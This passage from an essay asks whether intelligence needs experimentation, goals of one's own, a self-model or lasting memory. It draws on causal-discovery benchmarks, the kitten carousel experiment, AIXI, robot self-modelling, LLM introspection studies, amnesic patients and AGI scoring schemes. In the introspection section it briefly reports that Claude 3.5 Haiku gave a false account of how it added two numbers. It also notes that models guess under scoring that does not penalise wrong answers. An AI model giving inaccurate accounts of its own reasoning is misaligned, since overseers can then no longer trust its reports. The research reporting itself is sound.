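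They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to alter objects to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. In the prompt's four worked examples, the answer was always one of two properties. Chinchilla could then handle cases where the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

These results count against the claim that a passive learner can never learn how to find causes. But the learner still had to intervene when it met a new system, because the recordings contained nothing about that system's causal links. Lampinen and colleagues also stress that active learning can be much more efficient for people, animals and machines, and that their test systems were small and simple.

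Newer models score better on causal questions, but they may be reciting causes they have read about, which researchers call the "causal parrot" problem. *CausaLab* (2026) avoids this by generating a new hidden system for each episode. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the variables random strings for names. They had 13 models run experiments within a budget to find which variables directly affect an outcome.

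The word "directly" makes the task hard. Suppose a man's phone use causes bad sleep, which makes him late for work. Taking away his phone would make him more punctual, so a simple experiment might suggest that phones cause lateness directly. To test for a direct effect, an experimenter would change his phone use while holding his sleep fixed.

When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with 9 when the experiments were uncontrolled. It was much worse at arranging experiments itself. In another 15 trials, they showed it the causal links and asked only how strong the effects were, and it never ran a controlled experiment.

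Across all the models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to the design of experiments rather than to the reasoning afterwards. Their method probably inflates that figure because it assigns each error to the earliest stage that went wrong, and a model that never tested a variable had no chance to misread the result. The comparison between 14 and 9 is cleaner evidence, though 15 systems is a small sample.

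Someone who had read thousands of papers but never worked in a laboratory might perform roughly this way, which fits the view that people learn to experiment by experimenting. But developers also train the models by trial and error on tasks such as coding, so the models are not purely passive learners. Liu and colleagues also gave a five-step written procedure to three models that had never run a controlled experiment unprompted, and all three then did so. They still performed worse than stronger models, but the instructions had given them part of what practice was supposed to teach.

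A second test supports the same conclusion. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) scored systems on how well they recovered causal links with a limited number of interventions. A standard statistical algorithm, a fixed procedure that had never learned anything by acting, scored highest at 42.7%. Sonnet 4.6 got 31.7% and GPT-5.4 got 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for random guessing. Deb and colleagues present the scores mainly as a check on the test itself, so they are weak evidence of how good the models are.

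### The kittens in the carousel

Reading might still leave out something that only moving around provides. The classic evidence is a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes the experiment and its aftermath. Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. In each pair, one kitten walked and pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a glass surface over a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so.

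Hein and colleagues tested whether riding had just made the passive kittens reluctant to move in response to what they saw. They had each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kittens later passed the tests with the eye they had used while walking and failed them with the other.

Other researchers found the original study hard to replicate. One team suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. It had some kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. The kittens that paid more attention learned to judge depth without walking. Bermejo and colleagues point out that these kittens were not wholly passive, since they could move their heads and direct their attention. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports another doubt, that the passive kittens in the original study may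 have seen depth perfectly well but not yet learned to connect what they saw with how to move their legs.

Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three views of how movement relates to learning to perceive: it merely helps, it is causally necessary, or it is part of what such learning is. These roughly match the instrumental, developmental and constitutive readings of "required". Most researchers at the time settled on the first view. Today, enactivists, who hold that a mind consists in a living creature's active interaction with its world, defend the constitutive view. The experiments do not show which view is right, and they concern seeing and stepping, which are quite different from reasoning.

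The evidence on learning by acting therefore supports an instrumental requirement and only part of a developmental one. Somebody has to intervene in the world to distinguish most causes from correlations. The first intelligent animals had no records to learn from, so they had to intervene themselves. A later learner can start from existing records, and the world-model theorems require only that a robustly capable system have a causal model, regardless of how it acquired it. When the records are not enough, the learner has to act or have someone act for it. For example, Chai and Railton describe a system in smart glasses that gives the wearer instructions for a physical task and adjusts its advice according to the results.

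### Problems of one's own

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that only living things can pick out what is relevant. A kitchen contains an unlimited number of facts, but a person who walks in notices a smell of gas and never considers the distance from the kettle to the third tile on the floor. Organisms live in what the paper calls a large world, where cues are scarce and ambiguous and few problems are well defined, whereas an algorithm works in a small world, where the rules have already fixed what can count as a problem.

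They argue that relevance depends on one's goals, and Jaeger had already traced an organism's own goals to self-maintenance. An organism that stops rebuilding itself dies, so some things are good for it and others bad. In their view, nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, so nothing is relevant to it, and it cannot solve the problem of relevance because the problem never arises for it.

Even a bacterium swimming towards sugar has a stake of this kind. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to illustrate three conditions for agency from the enactive tradition. The bacterium keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, things can go well or badly by its own standards, and it steers how it interacts with its surroundings instead of just being pushed about.

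*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) applies the same idea to intelligence. Things matter to an organism because it depends precariously on its environment. A tool has no such dependence, so Bruiger concludes that it shows only the "derived intelligence" of whoever designed or uses it.

AlphaZero counts against that conclusion. Its engineers gave it its purpose, but they could not have found its moves, so its skill was not a copy of theirs. Bruiger also defines intelligence, in biological terms, as the ability to survive, which makes every living thing intelligent. He admits that this sounds trivial. Under this definition, people also couldn't use the word to distinguish a physicist from a plant, which is the kind of distinction they mostly use it for.

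Jaeger and colleagues have the better argument, because it concerns the ability to tell what is relevant. A system without that ability would fail at a great many tasks, and anyone could check whether it did.

### Borrowed goals

The weak step in the enactivist argument is the move from requiring a goal to requiring a goal of one's own. A defence lawyer reading 4,000 pages of evidence stops at the time printed on a parking ticket because it puts her client on the other side of town. The client is the one who may go to prison. The lawyer may dislike him, and her daily life will be the same whether or not he goes free. An enactivist can reply that she has a career to protect and first learned to care about things as a hungry baby. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the time on the ticket matters, which is that it supports her client's alibi.

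People do not invent their goals from nothing either. Natural selection gave them hunger and a dislike of pain, and upbringing supplied much of the rest. A boy who grows up among fishermen, for example, may want a boat. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that a goal is the organism's own if it helps keep the organism alive, wherever the goal came from. But many human goals don't help keep a person alive. A hunger striker can plan her campaign brilliantly while it destroys her body. *Transforming Agency* accepts that human goals go beyond biological values, and treats a person partly as a mesh of habits that asserts its own identity. But if habits can set a standard of success, a living body may not be the only thing that can.

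Another way to test the argument is to change only what is at stake. Suppose the owner of a chess program decides to delete it if it loses tonight. Its survival now depends on the game, but it plays the same moves. Or suppose a mathematician takes a potion that protects her from hunger, illness and old age. She might eventually lose interest in her work, but she could surely still follow a proof the next morning.

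Jaeger and colleagues would say that the owner had merely imposed a motive on the program from outside. They could add that the mathematician formed her interests while she was still mortal. But then she would, at most, have needed mortality to become intelligent, and could do without it afterwards.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* casts doubt on whether intelligence requires having one's survival at stake. It describes survival as just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing world, and suggests that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could also produce intelligence. No one has shown this for general intelligence. If it is right, survival mattered because it was hard and varied, and the risk of death was incidental.

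A language model's sense of relevance is second-hand, like its knowledge of experiments. The people who wrote its training text had needs that shaped what they thought was worth mentioning, so gas leaks come up far more often than the distance from a kettle to a tile. But a medical student also learns mostly from her teachers which symptoms matter, and she can still make a clever diagnosis.

Jaeger and colleagues also claim that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms find what is relevant. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the same theory of relevance, which the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors, and others put forward in 2012, into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. The two projects are compatible, since an algorithm can capture part of a process without capturing all of it. But people also miss relevant things,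 such as the gas they left on or the time on a parking ticket. Human intelligence manages with a sense of relevance that is good enough, and the argument that no algorithm can capture the whole process does not show that a machine's sense of relevance must fall short of that standard.

Having something at stake matters more when nobody has posed the problem. Bruiger notes that solving problems and finding the ones worth solving are different skills. For example, a tenant looking for her keys notices the smell of gas, while a program instructed to log the boiler's pressure just reports that the pressure is normal. An instruction to keep everyone in the building safe would make the smell relevant to the program too, but someone would have to think of giving it.

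Chai and Railton argue that the more of an agent's responses are built in, the less it can adapt to changing circumstances, and that natural agents revise even their final goals. They add that people set most goals for current AI systems, but that the concept of agency doesn't require this. An agent's ability to examine and revise its goals matters for whether it deserves blame, and it would also help a system that had to run a building for years without new instructions. Such a system may well need goals of its own to do the job. But if a program traces a gas leak at the landlord's request, the request doesn't make its solution any less intelligent.

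## Whether intelligence needs a self-model or a sense of self

A program that ran a building for years would need information about itself as well as the building. It would need to detect when its smoke sensor on the third floor had failed. If it often misclassified steam as smoke, it would work better if it had a record of those errors and asked a caretaker before evacuating everyone. It is much less clear that it would need a sense of being someone.

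People use the word "self" for three things. One is the system's own body or hardware, such as a broken sensor. Another is metacognition, which means keeping track of what the system knows and can do, including whether it might mistake steam for smoke. The third is the sense of self, the feeling of being somebody. People who say that a machine has no self usually mean that it has no sense of self, but the best arguments that intelligence needs a self concern hardware and metacognition.

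### An agent outside its own world

AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, has no self-model. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what it lacks with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. Nothing in the game can affect his brain, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her brain is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can damage it, and it is too small to hold a detailed model of a world that includes her.

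AIXI's mathematics puts it in Alexei's position, although real machines are in Emmy's. None of the programs that AIXI considers as explanations of its world contains a computer running AIXI, because no program can carry out AIXI's calculation. AIXI therefore cannot arrive at the hypothesis that a particular computer is running it, whatever it observes. If its robot arm held an anvil over that computer, AIXI could predict a loud noise and a dent, but it could not work out that its choices depended on what was inside.

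This need not make AIXI reckless in general. After a fire had scorched the arm, AIXI would learn from the low rewards to keep the arm out of fires. People who believed that their minds were immaterial souls also avoided physical danger. But AIXI could not learn from experience to avoid damage that it would not survive, so it would have to reason from how it is built.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem in worlds that contain two AIXI agents. Neither agent can consider the true hypothesis about the other, so the usual proofs that AIXI will do well no longer apply. An agent that cannot represent itself also cannot represent its equals, which matters in any negotiation.

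Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that mind and matter are separate, and review attempts to fix this separation. One variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about both its own behaviour and its environment, and learns to predict them. They also tried the most obvious fix, in which the agent treats its actions and observations as one long sequence to predict. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn a world in which each reward repeats its last action. They don't know whether it would also fail when it picks its own actions.

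Self-knowledge can even lead an agent to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take either $5 or $10, cares only about money and knows its own program. It takes the five if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "If I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get nothing." If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the five and not the ten. P would then be true, because in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Since the agent knows its own program, it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this can also prove P. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five. People reliably take the ten, but nobody has a fully satisfactory theory of how an agent should reason about itself.

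AIXI gets a perfect score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence without a self-model, so on their definition a self-model is not a constitutive requirement for intelligence. But the environments in their measure can only send the agent observations and rewards, and cannot damage its hardware. Because the measure doesn't test whether an agent can look after its hardware, a perfect score is weak evidence about whether machines that can break need a self-model. A machine that has to foresee new kinds of damage to itself does need information about how it is built.

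### What a good regulator has to model

The good-regulator theorem, a forerunner of the world-model theorems, seems to support a stronger conclusion. Conant and Ashby claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. If so, a creature that keeps its own temperature and blood sugar steady would seem to need a model of itself.

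A greenhouse illustrates what they proved. Half the days are hot and half are cold. A machine can open the vents or turn on a heater, and the right choice keeps the greenhouse at 20°C. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the temperature is always the same and grows as the temperature becomes less predictable. Suppose the machine always opens the vents on hot days, but on cold days it turns on the heater only half the time and otherwise lets the temperature fall to 5°C. The greenhouse is then at 20°C on 75% of days and at 5°C on the rest, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits. Using the heater more often on cold days makes the commoner outcome commoner still, which lowers the entropy, and using it every time lowers the entropy to zero.

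The same reasoning works in general. A regulator is not the best possible if it produces different outcomes by varying its response to the same state, because shifting its choices towards the likelier outcome always lowers the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives one fixed response to each state. In the theorem, "model" means only a rule of this kind, such as opening the vents when it is hot and turning on the heater when it is cold.

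Richens and Everitt object that such a rule can be trivial. A waterproof lid keeps a barrel of flour dry in any weather, and the rule for the lid gives the same response to every state. Because only sameness matters, a greenhouse permanently stuck at 50°C would also count as a perfect success. Conant and Ashby allow that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though they consider those regulators needlessly complex. The blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the simplest regulator acts as if it had first worked out the system's state, which does not show that anything inside it does so.

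Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version without these gaps. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, the agent and its environment always stay within a set of joint states designated as good. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what the agent senses. These beliefs may again be trivial, and Virgo and colleagues stress that they are partly the observer's interpretation.

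Their theorem also covers an agent that regulates itself, for example by keeping its body temperature within limits, but the model it guarantees is still a model of the environment. A creature can therefore regulate itself without any description of itself beyond the minimal one contained in rules such as "sweat when hot and shiver when cold".

### Robots that learn their own shape

Robots give better evidence that a self-model is useful. In 2006 the engineers Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 models of its body that might explain the readings. It then looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because testing that movement would rule out the most mistaken models. After 16 rounds it used the best model to plan a way of walking.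 When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot repeated the process, found that the leg was shorter and developed a different gait.

*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes this method and proposes an alternative. The alternative algorithm uses an outdated self-model, which describes the robot before it was damaged, and avoids any movement whose real result differs from the model's prediction. A six-legged robot recovered a usable gait this way after 25 tests, without identifying the damaged part.

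Some robots recover from damage without modelling themselves. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes robots that update a self-model from robots that search directly for behaviour that works. Direct search can do very well on one clearly defined task, such as walking, but a self-model is useful for more than one task because the same information can help a robot sense forces, plan movements and steer.

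Avtges and colleagues used a self-model in a soft robotic wrist that estimates forces from how its body bends. They listed 54 places where someone could cut or melt one of its plastic actuators, and trained the system on samples with known damage. After new damage, the system combines several ready-made descriptions of damage, weighting them to fit a few seconds of fresh measurements. It adapted to cuts, burns and glue repairs in under a minute, reducing the errors in its force estimates by 90%. The system treats damage and repair alike, as changes to the body.

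Other self-models are visual. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a robot to predict which points in space its body would occupy in any position. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the workspace, and the robot used them to plan movements and locate damage. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), a robot arm with a bent part detected the change and corrected its self-model after training on new data.

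These robots show that information about one's own body is useful when the body can change and the tasks vary, but not that it is part of intelligence. Evidence from some human patients suggests that it is not. After a stroke, a few people who cannot move their left arm sincerely deny that anything is wrong with it. When asked to lift a tray of glasses, such a patient may grip only the right side and tip the glasses over. The patients' mistaken idea of their body ruins plans that involve the arm, but some of them otherwise reason normally.

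### Knowing what one knows

Metacognition matters for tasks such as crosswords and tests. Suppose a system takes a test of 100 questions with four options each and knows 60 of the answers. A right answer adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and a blank scores 0. A random guess has a 1/4 chance of being right, so it scores 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2 on average. If the system can tell which 40 answers it doesn't know, it can leave them blank and avoid losing an average of 20 points by guessing.

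| What the system does | Expected right | Expected wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Answers only the 60 it knows | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Answers 50 it knows and 10 it wrongly thinks it knows | 52.5 | 7.5 | 45 |
| Answers nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system needs to know which 60% of the answers it knows, because knowing only the percentage would not help. Even rough knowledge of this helps, as the 45 points show. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and no answer earns zero, then answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%. If a doctor's wrong diagnosis does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%.

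If wrong answers aren't penalized, a system that guesses when it doesn't know the answer outscores one that declines, 70 to 60. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example from a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older model is slightly ahead if only right answers count. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the scores per 100 questions would be −51 for o4-mini and −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

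Solomonoff's ideal predictor could decide whether to answer the question without any information about itself. It could give each of the four options a probability of 1/4, and a one-line rule could leave the question blank whenever no option exceeded one half. But the predictor has unlimited computing power, so it never makes arithmetic mistakes. A woman multiplying two four-digit numbers in her head sometimes does. To decide whether to fetch a calculator, she needs information about herself, specifically how often she makes mistakes.

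The system in the test answers the same 60 questions correctly whether or not it knows which answers are right. On longer problems, however, an unnoticed mistake can prevent a solution. If a proof has 20 steps and each has a 5% chance of containing a slip, the whole proof is sound about 36% of the time. Correcting four out of five slips reduces the chance to 1% per step, and the proof is then sound about 82% of the time. Metacognition is therefore more central to intelligence than information about the body is, because noticing errors in an argument is part of reasoning well. But a person checking a proof has to examine its steps and need not think about herself.

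### Whether language models can look inward

Knowledge of oneself can come from outside. A man may learn from his wife that he snores, and a language model may learn from its training text that language models are bad at counting letters. Introspection is narrower than self-knowledge. *Latent Introspection* (2026) defines it as the capacity to report accurately on one's internal states, where the states cause the report and others could not make it without special access.

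In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of access by asking a model to predict a simple feature of an answer it would give, such as the second character, without giving the answer. They also trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions about the first model. Llama 70B was right about itself nearly half the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, was right about Llama roughly a third of the time. The advantage in self-prediction disappeared on more complex tasks.

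In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models questions about grammar and likely next words, and separately measured the probabilities that each model assigned to the relevant text. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, but the study did not find this.

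In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced in a model, added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. An injection also makes the model more likely to mention the concept, so it could write "volcano" for no apparent reason and then infer from its own text that somebody had tampered with it. The scoring rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore require the reply to report the thought before or as it names the concept. They also exclude replies that claim to detect an actual volcano rather than a thought about one.

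With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time, but it almost never reported an injected thought when Lindsey had injected nothing, so its reports were too accurate to be luck. Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how results with artificial injections apply to ordinary conditions.

A model may hold more information about its internal states than a low success rate on introspection tests suggests. In *Latent Introspection*, researchers injected a concept into an earlier part of a conversation, removed it and then asked the model about it. Standard tests missed any sign of the concept, but the model's internal activity held up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept had been injected, slightly more than is needed to narrow nine equally likely candidates to three. The effect was specific to introspection, which is evidence against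 the idea that an injection merely makes a model more likely to say yes. However, this information doesn't help a model solve problems if it never affects the model's answers.

A model can also solve a problem while giving a false account of how it did so. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, one part of its internal activity estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model answered correctly, but when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. Such cases show that intelligence does not require accurate introspection, although being able to introspect accurately would make a system's explanations more trustworthy.

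### The sense of being someone

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. After several circuits he realized that he was the shopper. He had known that somebody was making a mess, but he did nothing about his own sack until he thought "I am making a mess". In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry used the story to argue that such a thought explains what a person does in a way that no description without "I" can.

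This is a good argument that solving some problems requires information about which thing in the world is oneself. But that information can be very basic. Chai and Railton mention a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room by wandering around it. To use the map, it has to track its own position, and the marker for that position functions much as "I" did for Perry. Nobody supposes that the vacuum cleaner experiences itself as someone. Chai and Railton count self-reflection among the additional capacities of more sophisticated agents.

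Studies of people with depersonalisation disorder come closer to testing whether the experience of being a self matters to intelligence. People with the disorder feel detached from their own thoughts and bodies, as if they were watching a film of their lives, though they know this is only a feeling. In *Feeling Unreal*, Orna Guralnik and colleagues (2000) gave cognitive tests to 15 patients and 15 matched healthy people. The groups had comparable intellectual abilities, but the patients did worse on some measures of attention, short-term memory and spatial reasoning.

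The lower scores might mean that the sense of self helps people concentrate and remember. Equally, feeling unreal might be distracting, or something else, such as anxiety, might cause both the feeling and the lower scores. A study that compares two small groups at one time cannot distinguish these explanations. The comparable intellectual abilities are evidence that a person can have a badly disturbed sense of self and remain intelligent. But the patients had not lost it completely. A woman who complains that she feels unreal still thinks of herself as the one who feels that way, just as some people with severe amnesia can still describe their own character. Depersonalisation therefore does not show that a person can be intelligent without any conception of themselves.

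The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *Being No One* (2003) that nobody has ever been or had a self. Instead, the brain constructs a model of the person, which people don't recognize as a model. Metzinger calls the model "transparent" because people look through it without noticing it, as they would a clean window. Other philosophers reply that he has ruled out only an inner owner of experience, and that the whole living person can be the self.

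If Metzinger is right that people have no self, intelligence cannot require one, since people are intelligent. It might still require a transparent self-model, meaning one that the system doesn't recognize as a model. Metzinger regards this as a tool for controlling the body and planning ahead, but it is hard to see how transparency helps with planning. A pilot landing in fog can use her instruments to track height and speed while knowing that they are only instruments. Transparency may affect what a creature cares about. People notice a burn that feels like damage to themselves faster than a number on a screen, though a machine could give the number high priority.

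The information in a self-model therefore seems to help limited systems considerably in a changing world, most of all by letting them judge their own reliability. A system that cannot do this will waste effort and accept bad answers. There is no comparable evidence that the experience of being someone would also help it reason. The most likely exception is understanding other people. Someone who has felt embarrassed can guess why a colleague left the room, whereas a system without such experiences would have to learn this from descriptions. People learn a great deal from novels and friends about feelings they have never had, but no experiment has measured how much a system that has never felt anything could learn this way.

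## Memory that lasts from one day to the next

Some people with severe amnesia can describe their own character accurately but cannot say what they ate half an hour ago. A language model without saved notes has a similar gap, because it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. David Duffy compared this gap to Korsakoff's syndrome, but that illness often affects planning and judgement too. People whose damage is mostly in and around the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, provide better evidence about whether intelligence requires lasting memory.

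### People who stopped forming new memories

H.M., an American motor winder, had epileptic seizures so severe that he could not work. In September 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, report that his IQ rose from 104 shortly before the operation to 112 about twenty months after it, perhaps because he was less drowsy. They found no loss of perception, abstract thinking or reasoning.

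However, he forgot almost everything that happened to him after the operation. Ten months after his family moved house he still did not know the new address, and they could not trust him to find his way home. The day after mowing the lawn, he would have to ask where the mower was. He did the same jigsaws day after day without getting any faster. He could hold a three-figure number in mind for several minutes, but lost it as soon as his attention moved to something else.

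Scoville and Milner compared patients' IQs with a "memory quotient" from a separate set of tests. The average on both scales is 100.

| Patient | IQ | Memory quotient | Memory for new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M., motor winder | 112 | 67 | Almost none |
| D.C., doctor | 122 | 70 | Almost none |
| M.B., former clerical worker | 78 | 60 | Almost none |
| I.S., whose operation spared the hippocampus | 122 | 125 | Normal |

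M.B.'s low IQ is hard to interpret, because Scoville and Milner give no earlier score and another psychologist found her verbal intelligence normal. D.C. is a clearer case. When Milner examined him, he did not know where he was, and said the place was naturally unfamiliar because he had arrived only the night before. He had been there for six weeks, but his explanation was a sensible conclusion from the evidence he had.

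H.M. could still learn some things. In one test he traced a shape while he could see his hand only in a mirror. *The Nature of Amnesia* reports that he made fewer errors over three days, though he did not remember having done the test before. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, also found some perceptual learning and some retention of very simple mazes. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at the age of 44 and 112 at 71 or 72, but it also reports problems with his language, so his impairment may not have been confined to memory. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes a later group of seven people with hippocampal damage who had an average IQ of 105 and no reported problems outside memory.

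*Memory as Social Glue* reports that K.C., who injured his head in a motorcycle accident in 1981, could no longer relive or imagine events in his own life. He kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident, and his general intellectual ability, language and working memory were intact. He could also learn new facts, though slowly. The accident had turned him from an extroverted thrill-seeker into a reserved man, and *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* argues that he could still update what he knew of his own traits. Another man, D.B., could not recall anything he had ever done. *Sameness and the self* reports that he still rated his own personality as reliably as healthy people his age did, and that his ratings agreed with how others saw him.

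### Growing up without remembering events

All of these people had normal memories as children. In 1997, however, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampal damage dated from birth or childhood (*Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory*). They could not give a reliable account of their day or find their way around familiar places. Yet all three attended mainstream schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

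*Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* describes a similar woman, H.C., who was born prematurely and whose hippocampi are about half the normal size. She graduated from a mainstream high school and completed a year of technical college, though she later left a cookery course after a year.

These cases are good evidence that a child can become intelligent without being able to remember most of the events of her life, but not that she can do so with no lasting memory at all. A girl who learns to read in September and can still read in June has memory continuity, even if she cannot remember a single lesson. If she kept nothing, she would have to learn every word again each morning, and it is hard to see how she could progress to sentences. Developing intelligence therefore almost certainly requires some kind of lasting learning. A language model also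 meets that requirement, because its weights keep changing throughout training.

### A zero for memory

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues consider lasting memory essential to general intelligence. They define AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure it, they adapt ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100.

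| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In the storage tests, the system has to recall things like the name of somebody it met the day before, the ending of a story it read then, or a shopping list from an earlier session. Retrieval is a separate ability because a model can draw on what it learned in training even if it stores nothing new.

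Most of these scores are now out of date. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on working out an unstated rule from feedback, the skill that card sorting measures in patients. Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 suggests that newer models would do better. The zero for storage is likely to last longer, because it reflects fixed weights rather than a lack of skill.

Hendrycks and colleagues say storage is perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. They warn that a system with a total score of 90 but a zero for storage would be severely limited by a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

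### How the average decides the verdict

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on storage. The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 900/10 = 90%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of 1/score, also approaches zero as any one score approaches zero.

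| Score for storage, with 100 on everything else | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The same system is therefore either nearly an AGI or nothing like one, depending on which mean is used. The arithmetic mean makes total amnesia look like a minor fault. The geometric mean has the opposite problem. If the other nine scores are perfect, going from remembering nothing to remembering 1% adds 63 points, while going from 1% to perfect memory adds only 37. GPT-5's other nine scores have a geometric mean of about 58%, and including storage reduces it to zero.

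Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between these averages by combining a whole family of them. For scores s₁ to s₁₀, each average in the family is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. The lower p is, the less a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is a point above the published total.)

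Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, because a single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero. That is why he gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 and not 0. The result depends heavily on which tiny number he uses, and no fact about the system is a reason to choose one over another. The system with nine perfect scores has a geometric mean of 25 if its zero counts as a millionth of full marks, and 6 if it counts as a trillionth.

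Fourati supports GPT-5's 24% score by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. Those results are closer to 24% than to 58%, but this is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common scale.

His more important argument is that strengths can't compensate for a missing essential ability, so a system that fails completely at memory or perception isn't general. Helen Keller's case makes this hard to accept. She would have scored close to zero on the visual and auditory tests, which would limit her to about 80 on the arithmetic mean and put her near zero on the geometric one. Yet she earned a university degree and wrote books. Fourati could sensibly reply that she perceived the world by touch, and that a system only needs some way to get information about its surroundings. But then it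 should also only need some way to get information about its past, such as written notes.

### Memory as part of a cluster

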